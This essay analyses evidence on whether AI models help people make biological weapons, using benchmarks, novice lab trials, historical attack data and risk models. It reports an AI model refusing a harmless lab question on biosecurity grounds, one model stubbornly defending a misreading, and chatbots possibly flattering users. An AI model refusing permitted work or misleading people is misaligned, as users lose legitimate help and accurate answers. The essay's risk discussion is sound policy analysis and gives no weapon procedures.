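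In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to develop the test, assessed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test and every other model SecureBio had tried, including leading open-weight models. Open-weight models are roughly six to ten months behind on difficult tasks generally. If they are as far behind in biology, one would match GPT-5.5 between October 2026 and February 2027.

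One informal comparison suggests that open-weight models may lag no further behind closed ones in biology than in other fields. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the molecular biologist Joshua Quick graded several models' reports on a harmless question about preparing medical samples. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%, and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. DeepSeek's report cost five cents. But the comparison used only one question and one grader, and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer the question on biosecurity grounds.

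### What the tests leave out

Experts write the questions in these tests and know which details matter, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly and judge whether the answer makes sense. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that everyday laboratory work also involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from published figures may miss. The company has made a new set of 100 tasks from raw experimental data, although a model that interprets such data well still can't do the physical work.

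SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 shows why the user's own knowledge matters. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model and found its reasoning strong. In one case, it proposed experiments that closely matched an unpublished study. But it also misread a paper and kept defending its mistake until somebody pointed out the error, which a virologist can do but a beginner probably can't.

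Many biology tasks have also become too easy to reveal anything about new models, according to *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real risks. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe a shift at SecureBio from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands someone's ability to do harm. The best way to measure that effect is to study people using the models.

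### Two trials with novices

Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much LLMs help novices with biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices at a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
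|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments | 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Task | Hard biology questions and coding problems, lasting up to 13 hours | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks |
| Models | Mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | The same generation, plus GPT-5 for the last two weeks |
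| Main result | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, and 6.6% without |

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, say in their summary that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. Even with AI, the novices got more than four out of five answers wrong, though many of the questions were too hard for experts as well.

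The next table shows average scores on the virology test and on a similar test about especially dangerous human pathogens. The scores for people come from Zhang and colleagues, and the scores for GPT-5.5 come from SecureBio's later assessment.

| | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Novices with the internet and mid-2025 AI | 27.7% | 41.3% |
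| Experts with the internet | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 52.0% | 64.7% |

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices generally had ample time. On the fourth test, on standard molecular biology methods, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The best model working alone scored 49.2%, so the novices often weren't getting as much help from the models as they could have. If people learn to use AI better, uplift could grow even without better models.

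AI gave novices no advantage on one long virology problem. Those without it scored 58.2% and those with it 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, and they suspect this removed the need to search for information, which is where AI would have helped. The result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. Still, it suggests that much of AI's benefit on the other problems came from finding the right information quickly.

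### What happened in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teaching, apart from safety training and a short course on using AI. The AI models ran without safety classifiers.

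Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Its clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, it was slightly larger and statistically significant.

The main result is much less informative than it sounds because so few people finished. The researchers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Almost everybody failed, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely,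 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people than the internet group completing the step in 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

The trial was easier than real life in some ways. Participants didn't have to buy anything or set up a laboratory, and they practised separate tasks without joining them into a single project. The harmless virus was also simpler to build than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants could work only in four-hour sessions and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. They also had to stop after eight weeks, while someone planning an attack might spend years on it.

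### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

Both results can be right, because answering a question and carrying out an experiment are different tasks. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and struggle to put into words, such as how to avoid contaminating a sample. Text is a poor way to teach it. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive, and the AI group became somewhat less confident over the eight weeks that the models were useful.

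Some failures happened before hand skill could matter, because participants had followed bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and then join them. Choosing the pieces requires no hand skill, so AI should have been good at it.

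In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had chosen correctly, but many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 33 used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. The gain would probably be smaller, because the people who got the design right may also have been better in the laboratory.

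Bad advice and lack of skill both seem to have held the novices back. Better models can correct the advice, but they wouldn't necessarily help the 17 people who had a workable plan and still failed.

### Have newer models changed the answer?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. They expect a new trial to find greater uplift. That seems likely for the planning stages, but they tested the newer models' advice without having new participants use it in the lab.

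Anthropic's assessments have also become more worrying. In May 2025 it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. By September 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that its model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" to make a known weapon. It thought the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, and described its judgement as somewhat uncertain. This is a company's opinion of its own product, and people who get meaningful help can still fall well short of success. The judgement also concerns people with some technical training, who are far fewer than everyone with a laptop.

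There is little evidence from real misuse, and it doesn't point to novices. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, including possible efforts to build biological weapons. In the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, described the findings as examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. SecureBio likewise thought that GPT-5.5 would be of limited value to novices because it gives only high-level answers to risky questions. Experienced people can fill in missing steps that would stop a beginner, and SecureBio thought they might still benefit.

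### How much weight can CivAI's estimate bear?

CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates AI's risks to the public, estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide could have recreated a virus like polio in 2022 and that AI has raised the number to 200,000, according to News From The States. Kiowa County Press's version of the story adds a projection of 1.5 million people in 2028. If the attempt rate and success rate stayed the same, the increase to 200,000 would multiply the expected number of successful attacks by almost seven, and the projected increase would multiply it by another seven and a half.

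Neither article explains how CivAI reached its numbers, and CivAI doesn't seem to have published a method. Without one, nobody can check who it counts as capable or how much of the increase comes from AI rather than cheaper equipment or a growing number of biology graduates.

The estimate also goes well beyond the trial evidence. Suppose 30,000 people were capable without AI, and AI multiplied that number by the same factor as success on a typical laboratory task in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The central estimate of about 1.4 would give about 43,000 people, and the top of the plausible range would give about 79,000. This comparison is crude, because newer models are better and the effect may differ among people with more experience. But nobody has measured an effect large enough to raise the number to 200,000.

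It is also unclear what the number counts. A CivAI representative told News From The States that recreating the virus would still take many difficult steps, including getting laboratory equipment and rare materials. If CivAI counted people who could understand the work but could not get the equipment and materials, its figure overstates N, the capable population. Many people are also vaccinated against polio, so someone who could make the virus might still be unable to kill thousands. The estimate is best treated as an informed guess about the direction of change, not as data for a risk calculation.

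In the same story, Neil Sahota, an AI adviser to the United Nations, said AI had made bioengineering feasible for an ambitious high-school student with the right tools. In the laboratory trial, one group, mostly undergraduates, had both the tools and AI, and about one in twenty of them finished.

### If skill, equipment and supplies are still scarce

Critics of the misuse argument object that AI removes only the knowledge barrier. How much this limits the number of people able to attempt an attack depends on whether those who have everything else an attack requires already have the knowledge.

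Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people have the skill, equipment and supplies for a project, and that 80,000 of them also know how to do it. A model that gave everyone the knowledge would raise the number of people able to do it by only 25%, to 100,000. Making the model cheaper or more widely available after that would not increase the number further. But if only 10,000 of the 100,000 had the knowledge before the model, it would increase the number tenfold.

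The real proportion is unknown. It must vary with the weapon, because AI can add little to a method that any trained biologist can follow but a lot to one that only a few specialists understand. In either case, the newcomers would mostly be people who already work or study in laboratories, who might include technicians, recent graduates or scientists from neighbouring fields. This group is much smaller than the general public, but not tiny.

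Price trends are another reason to expect the physical obstacles to last longer than the intellectual ones. The cost of a given AI capability falls by a factor of perhaps 3 to 10 a year. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that making DNA was only about 20 times cheaper in 2025 than in 2005. That is a fall of around 14% a year. Reading DNA has become about a million times cheaper since 2003, but building an organism also requires making DNA. Many DNA suppliers also screen orders.

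Transformer argues that history is somewhat reassuring because biological expertise has spread widely without a matching rise in attacks. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This doesn't show which obstacle has kept attacks rare, because almost none of those graduates would want to commit one.

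Forecasters also seem to believe that other obstacles matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be only twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial showed that AI made success five times as likely. These estimates are opinions, and forecasters in the same exercise overestimated how many novices would succeed in the original trial.

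### Could AI lower the other barriers too?

SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that critics overstate how hard laboratory skills are to acquire. They distinguish basic skills from expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure reliably in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which very many people already have. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

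The laboratory trial partly supports them. Within eight weeks, more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, far more than the researchers expected. But few people in either group finished the whole sequence, so a novice who can learn each skill may not be able to combine them all.

If the reply is right and basic laboratory skill is both common and enough for an attack, AI could add many capable people, provided that a lack of specialist knowledge was the main thing holding them back. Otherwise, a large number of people were already capable. That would weaken the argument about AI, because AI would add proportionally fewer people and something else, most likely a lack of motive, would have to explain why attacks are so rare.

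*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) likewise warns that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work alone. But making explosives differs from growing a virus, and he built his bomb before today's AI models existed, so the case is better evidence of what persistence can achieve than of how much AI helps.

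AI could also teach skills more directly. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a hypothetical "AI Lab Coach" that helps people when their experiments go wrong. Such a coach would need to see the work, but four in ten members of the AI group in the laboratory trial never showed a model a picture of theirs. Video and augmented reality might help where text did not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that helped fund the trial, identifies specialised biology software as another barrier that AI could lower in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). An AI agent can choose and run programs that used to require an expert, even if it makes no scientific discoveries itself.

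Machines could eventually replace some of the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment, so the person making the request needs much less practical expertise. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and repaired some of its faults. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals. Turner stresses that the work doesn't show that novices could use the laboratory to do anything dangerous.

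People can copy a file of an AI model's weights, but each new automated laboratory needs its own machines, supplies and staff. The laboratory's operator can refuse a customer or stop an experiment, however cheap AI becomes. This barrier would weaken much more if the machines became cheap enough for people to own.

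## How many people would try, and do newcomers differ from experts?

The number of attacks depends both on how much AI helps with laboratory work and on the share of people it helps who want to kill. Nobody has measured that share, either among today's experts or among the newcomers AI might make capable. A few groups have wanted mass death, but history offers too few cases to predict much about what would happen if many more people became capable.

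### Amodei's claim about ability and motive

Amodei argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. Someone who could release one is likely to have a PhD in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person rarely wants to kill huge numbers of people for no personal benefit. He suggests that ability and motive may therefore be "negatively correlated". An AI model that could guide anybody through the work would break this link by giving the loner a virologist's ability.

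*Dark Speculation* (2025) credits Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, with a similar idea, that the people who know how to make a bioweapon and the people who want to use one barely overlap, and that AI could bridge the gap. In an interview quoted by his critic Thorstad (2023) in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who might include someone "omnicidal", or wanting to kill everyone, could grow thousands or millions of times larger. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise expects orders of magnitude more skilled people to bring orders of magnitude more risk. Risk would grow in proportion only if newcomers were as likely to attack as experts. Amodei's stronger claim implies that newcomers are more likely to attack.

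### Stable people, or people with something to lose?

Amodei's description of experts contains two explanations for their restraint. One is that years of training weed out people who are too unstable or impatient to finish. AI would let people skip much of that training. But he concedes that even a project guided by AI might take months, which would require more patience than most disturbed people have. A long project would therefore weed out some of the same people that training does.

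The other explanation is that expertise gives people something to lose. A scientist caught planning an attack would lose a salary, a reputation and probably their freedom. AI can make somebody capable without giving them a career to protect, although many newcomers would have jobs and families. Experts can also lose this reason for restraint, because a scientist who is fired, or whose work AI takes over, still has the skill. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, names large economic shifts as one thing that could increase the number of disgruntled people interested in bioweapons.

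Both explanations suggest the order in which people become capable matters. If the first newcomers already work or study in laboratories, they will have been through much of the same selection as experts and have nearly as much to lose. People with no training or career would become capable later, if at all. If Amodei is right, newcomers' attempt rate would then start close to that of experts and rise as the work got easier.

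### Does the record support the claim?

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict Amodei's view that most people with the motive to attack lack high ability. He replies that if a successful attack takes high ability, the people who succeed will be those who have it. He predicts that less able people would begin to attack if AI removed the need for ability, as they already do in crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings.

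The best public data neither confirm nor refute him. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a University of Maryland database of 541 named people who used or sought chemical, biological or radiological weapons without working for a state. Education levels are known for only 148 of them, of whom 105 had at least some university education, including 54 with some postgraduate education. These figures may overstate how educated the group was, because reporters are probably more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one. Twelve people in the database carried out plots that killed five or more, with 203 deaths in total. Only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education, and all had criminal rather than ideological motives. Poisoning several people evidently doesn't require a degree, but these cases are weak evidence about who could make a contagious virus.

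Binder also finds that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare, and that the known cases are crimes involving insiders. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 also appear to have come from an insider, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins. Training and a career in the field therefore don't reliably prevent people from misusing biological agents.

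A group can also recruit people with the skills it lacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to start an apocalyptic war, had trained scientists among its members, including Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology at Kyoto University. Its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known harm, but in 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 people. The mismatch between ability and motive that Amodei describes therefore protects society mainly from individuals and small groups that can't attract experts, and AI would help these people most.

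### Why are there so few attacks?

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it", and answered that most people don't want to commit it. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly said that experts can have the skills for a bioweapon without wanting to use one.

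The practitioners Olvera interviewed, who have decades of laboratory experience, add that people who do want to cause harm have good reasons not to choose a biological weapon. Nobody can aim a virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating one's own side in advance would reveal the plan. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, gun, chemical weapon or cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable. AI also makes many of these alternatives easier, so it may not make biological weapons relatively more attractive.

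Attackers' choices fit this account. Ouvry, a company that sells protective equipment, counts 201,183 terrorist events over 49 years. Nearly half involved explosives and 32% firearms, while only 36, about one in 5,600, involved biological weapons. Binder knows of 32 plots in which the plotters gave up on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least 12 of those led to a plot with conventional weapons. One British couple planned to use the poison ricin and then turned to a bomb.

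However, this reasoning applies best to people with a political or personal goal that uncontrolled killing would damage. Someone who wants as many deaths as possible would see a virus that spreads out of control as an advantage. Amodei accepts that biological weapons may not appeal to most disturbed individuals, since they don't suit military-style fantasies, can't easily target particular people and might infect the attacker. He calls this the best objection to his argument but considers it "very flimsy protection". He points out that ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, can be very patient. The practitioners' case explains why few people attempt such attacks, but it doesn't show that attempts would be rare enough to keep the public safe if millions of people were able to make them.

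### How many people have wanted mass death?

Researchers have counted cases and named individuals, but most of those involved wanted something much less than a catastrophe.

| Source | What it covers | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Carus | Illicit use of biological agents, 1900–2000 | 27 confirmed terrorist cases, of which 8 involved acquiring an agent, 5 involved using one or trying to, and 1 harmed people |
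| Binder, events | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots and attacks, 1990–2024 | 593 events, including 284 attacks or attempts, 28 of them biological |
| Binder, people | Named individuals, 1932–2024 | 541 people, of whom 245 sought or used biological agents, more than half of them toxins |

Toxins are poisons made by living things and don't spread from person to person, so most of the 245 people in the last row were not trying to start an epidemic. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) records only one terrorist attack that harmed people, and it was not meant to kill. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella to keep residents from voting in a local election. The attack made an estimated 751 people ill, all of whom survived.

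Carus identifies at least two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E., that clearly wanted to use biological agents for mass murder. R.I.S.E. was formed by two men who planned to kill most of the human race so that it could start again. Neither group had the capability to carry out its plans. These cases are important evidence that some people have had the motive, as Carus concludes. But two known groups in a century, among billions of people, is also evidence that such groups are rare.

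The number of cases has not grown steadily as biology has become easier. Nineteen of Carus's 27 terrorist cases occurred in the 1990s. US officials reportedly told senators in 1998 that a biological attack was highly likely within ten years. The anthrax letters came three years later, but the wave of attacks many people feared never occurred. In Binder's data, ideologically motivated events have generally declined since about 2000, and every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has involved a toxin. If attempts depended mainly on how many people had the skills, they should have become more common as expertise spread.

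### Émile Torres on people who would destroy the world

Émile Torres, a writer who has studied the most extreme motives, compares two worlds in *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016). In one, nearly everyone has access to many weapons that could destroy the world. In the other, a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon. The second world seems safer only if we ignore people's motives, because one person with access and the will to use the weapon could destroy it, while the first could survive if nobody wanted to use the weapons.

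According to *Who shapes global risk*, Torres defines an apocalyptic agent as anyone who would press a button that instantly killed every human being. This rules out most ordinary terrorists, who want to change society rather than end it. The examples include people with apocalyptic religious beliefs, radical environmentalists and "idiosyncratic" individuals, such as school shooters. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later sorted such people by whether they aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, start an apocalyptic war or cause extinction. These categories help to recognise a threat, but they don't show how many people belong in each.

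Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, come closest to giving a number for how many people would try. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will decide to exterminate humanity. If a handful means eight, that is one person in a billion, and a random group of a million capable people would have about a 0.1% chance of including at least one. This is only a lower bound, and it leaves out people who would settle for killing thousands or millions, who are presumably more common.

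Kallenborn and Ackerman also argue that an attack on that scale would currently be much harder for an individual than for a group, and that a group needs a shared ideology. Few ideologies could lead people to want everyone dead. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest three: the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and a form of utilitarianism that aims only to minimise suffering. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the third.

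### Why the make-up of the capable population matters

The number of attempts depends heavily on how likely newcomers are to try. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 experts can make a certain weapon and AI then makes another 900,000 people capable, so the capable population grows tenfold. The table shows the expected number of attempts under three assumptions about each group's attempt rate.

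| Yearly attempt rates | Attempts by experts | Attempts by newcomers | Total per year | Compared with experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 in a million, newcomers 1 in 10 million | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 1.9 times |
| Both groups 1 in a million | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 10 times |
| Experts 1 in 10 million, newcomers 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 91 times |

There are nine newcomers for every expert, so the increase follows a simple rule:

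total attempts ÷ attempts by experts alone = 1 + 9r

Here r is the newcomers' attempt rate divided by the experts' rate.

The first row could be right if wanting to attack usually depends on already working with pathogens, as it may have for the sender of the anthrax letters. An expert who develops a grievance already has a laboratory, while most newcomers would never think of using their new ability to attack. The last row is Amodei's case.

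The total number of attempts is slightly lower with the 91-fold increase than with the tenfold one. Newcomers make 0.9 attempts a year in both cases, and the increase is larger only because experts made fewer attempts to begin with. The future danger therefore depends mostly on the newcomers' attempt rate, but the comparison with experts matters because only experts have a track record. If we assumed that newcomers behave like experts, we would overestimate the number of attempts about fivefold in the first case and underestimate it about ninefold in the last.

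Newcomers would probably also fail more often. If their attempts succeeded a tenth as often as experts', the expected number of successful attacks would rise by a factor of 1.09 in the first case, 1.9 in the second and 10 in the third. So even on Amodei's assumption about motive, newcomers' inexperience could cancel out much of the effect of their numbers.

### Could cheap capability change people's motives?

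In the example so far, each group's attempt rate is fixed, but making an attack easier might also change how many people want to try.

The best-supported effect is that people are more likely to attempt something if they expect it to work. After airports introduced screening, attempts by ordinary hijackers fell. Some of the plotters in Binder's data who switched to conventional weapons may have done so because their original plan was too hard. If so, good advice from an AI model might have kept them to that plan. This inference is reasonable, but Binder calls for more research into why people abandon such plots, and nobody has tested whether AI affects the decision.

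Imitation might matter more after a first successful attack. In a footnote, Amodei describes styles of mass murder as fads, with serial killing common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings becoming more common over the next two decades, but he gives no data. Hijackers clearly copied successful hijackings, but the evidence on mass shootings is mixed. Carus's figures may show imitation in biological cases. Of 180 confirmed cases in the twentieth century, 153 date from the 1990s, and many of these were anthrax hoaxes. The idea of an anthrax threat seems to have spread quickly, though better reporting could explain part of the increase, and a hoax requires no technical ability. No individual or terrorist group is known to have killed thousands of people with a biological weapon, so imitators have had no such attack to copy.

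A chatbot might also encourage someone who is already angry. Amodei says that people have used language models in attacks that didn't involve biology, but this doesn't show that the models made them want to attack. In a discussion of propaganda, he also cites "AI psychosis", in which chatbot users seem to lose touch with reality, as a sign that models can have a powerful psychological influence. A model might strengthen a lonely user's grievance by flattering them or weaken it by challenging them, but both effects are conjecture in the case of mass-casualty attacks.

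It is similarly uncertain whether attackers would still need accomplices. If AI could do the work of several people, an individual would no longer need to find others who shared the same extreme beliefs, a restriction that Kallenborn and Ackerman find reassuring. There would also be no accomplices who might object or go to the police.

New kinds of weapons could also attract new people. Amodei and Olvera both raise the possibility of pathogens that target people of a particular ancestry, which might appeal to those who now reject biological weapons as indiscriminate. Olvera cautions that such pathogens may never be feasible.

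Finally, some people might hold back because they expect to be caught. In Binder's data, the number of abandoned and foiled plots seems to rise and fall with enforcement, but this is weak evidence of deterrence because more policing also uncovers more plots. Deterrence should work best on people who have a lot to lose. Airport security had no significant effect on attempts by terrorists, and someone who expects to die in an attack has little reason to fear prison. Using a private copy of an open-weight model would lower the chance of being caught, though buying laboratory supplies could still attract attention.

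### Why the attempt rate is so hard to measure

To work out the attempt rate, researchers would have to count both attempts and capable people, which are both hard to count. Plotters work in secret, and a failed biological attack can go unnoticed or be mistaken for natural illness. Binder's team used only public sources and had to leave out anyone the authorities had not identified. More than a third of the people in its database operated in the United States, probably because American courts publish more than most, so plots elsewhere may be missing. *Pick Your POICN*, which introduces a similar database, notes that most research on this kind of terrorism relies on theory or a handful of prominent cases.

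The events are not independent either. A single group accounted for 22 of the 24 events that China reported between 1990 and 2024, and all 22 took place in 1998. The surges in attacks during the early 1990s, in 2007 and from 2014 to 2017 came mainly from Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda in Iraq and Islamic State. Dozens of events might therefore reflect only a few decisions to pursue such weapons.

Estimates of how many people are capable differ even more. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans have the resources and skill to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and up to three times as many if the private sector is included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network estimated 40 to 70 in academia, because he thought very few could do the hardest step and work unobserved for long enough.

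This disagreement has a large effect on what a quiet period can show. If no attempts occur, there is a standard way to find the highest rate that is still plausible:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ (capable people × years)

Suppose that no American capable of attacking with an engineered virus attempted it in 25 years. If 30,000 people were capable, we could rule out an attempt rate above about one in 250,000 a year, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no attempts would be below 5%. If 50 were capable, we could rule out only rates above about one in 400. In either case, the true rate could still be one in a million or one in ten million, and a tenfold difference like that among newcomers can separate a modest increase in attempts from a very large one.

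The known cases of intended mass murder don't narrow the range much. Even if the two groups that Carus identified were the only ones in the twentieth century, with so few cases the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about one group every 14 years to one every 400. Neither group had an effective biological weapon, so these cases show that some people want to commit mass murder, but not how often capable people try. A related difficulty arises in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which assesses how smaller wars would affect catastrophic terrorism and expresses less confidence about the effect on attempts than on their success.

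History shows that the attempt rate is above zero and, where the number of experts is known, that the rate among them isn't very high. It can't measure the rate among people who have never had the ability, so any estimate of that rate, such as the one in Righetti's bioterrorism report for GovAI, relies partly on judgement. The closest available comparison is violence that already takes little skill, such as mass shootings, which shows that some untrained people kill when they have the means. Nobody has been able to observe whether the same people would spend months growing a virus.

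## How much do published risk estimates rise when more people become capable?

Luca Righetti's 2025 model for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate yearly risk from the number of capable people. In his main AI scenario, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises about elevenfold, and the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to roughly 1%. Risk rises less than the number of people because most of the newly capable come from groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to attack. His attempt rates are rough judgements, and either percentage could be wrong by about a factor of ten.

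### How Righetti counts capable people

Righetti considers only deliberate attacks by one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He sorts potential attackers by education and leaves out anyone who could not afford the equipment, which he thinks would cost between $10,000 and $100,000.

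To estimate the number of biologists with laboratory training, he starts with the roughly 2,600 relevant PhDs that American universities award each year. He multiplies by 16 for the years of graduates whose skills still count, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gives about 100,000 people, which he raises to 150,000 after checking private sources.

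He then estimates what share of each group could make a known virus about as complex as influenza in a working laboratory, and what share of those people could also handle the obstacles outside it, such as obtaining materials without being noticed. He multiplies each group's size by both shares to get the capable population. The attempt rate is the share of capable people who would spend at least a month on such an attack in a given year. He puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at about 20%. His calculation therefore has the same form as N × m × s.

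| Without further AI help | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who would succeed in the laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who would succeed outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Yearly attempts per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
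| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.005% |

STEM graduates have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The rows for capable people and the chance of an epidemic come from multiplying Righetti's central values. They add up to 97,500 people and a 0.15% chance.

Righetti's own total is 89,000 people. He ran 100,000 simulations that drew each input from a range, and the middle result of such simulations usually differs a little from the product of the middle inputs. His summary tables are a poor check on the total because they round the laboratory rate for the last group up to 0.1%, which gives between 124,000 and 152,000 people depending on the table. They also label the operational success rates as the share who would be "caught or stopped", which is the opposite of how the calculation uses them.

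PhDs make up a fifth of the capable people in this table but account for three-quarters of the risk.

The laboratory rates also depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in one month of work, 32% would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. Without AI, most of the STEM graduates who would succeed are people who would keep going for at least a year. An AI model that helped only people this persistent would therefore add few capable people. To add many, it would have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most give up.

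### Why eleven times the people means seven times the risk

Righetti's main scenario assumes that there are no new safeguards and that AI has passed two tests. In the first, AI lets an extra 10% of STEM graduates in a trial make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, AI helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams that had only the internet in 2023.

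| | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
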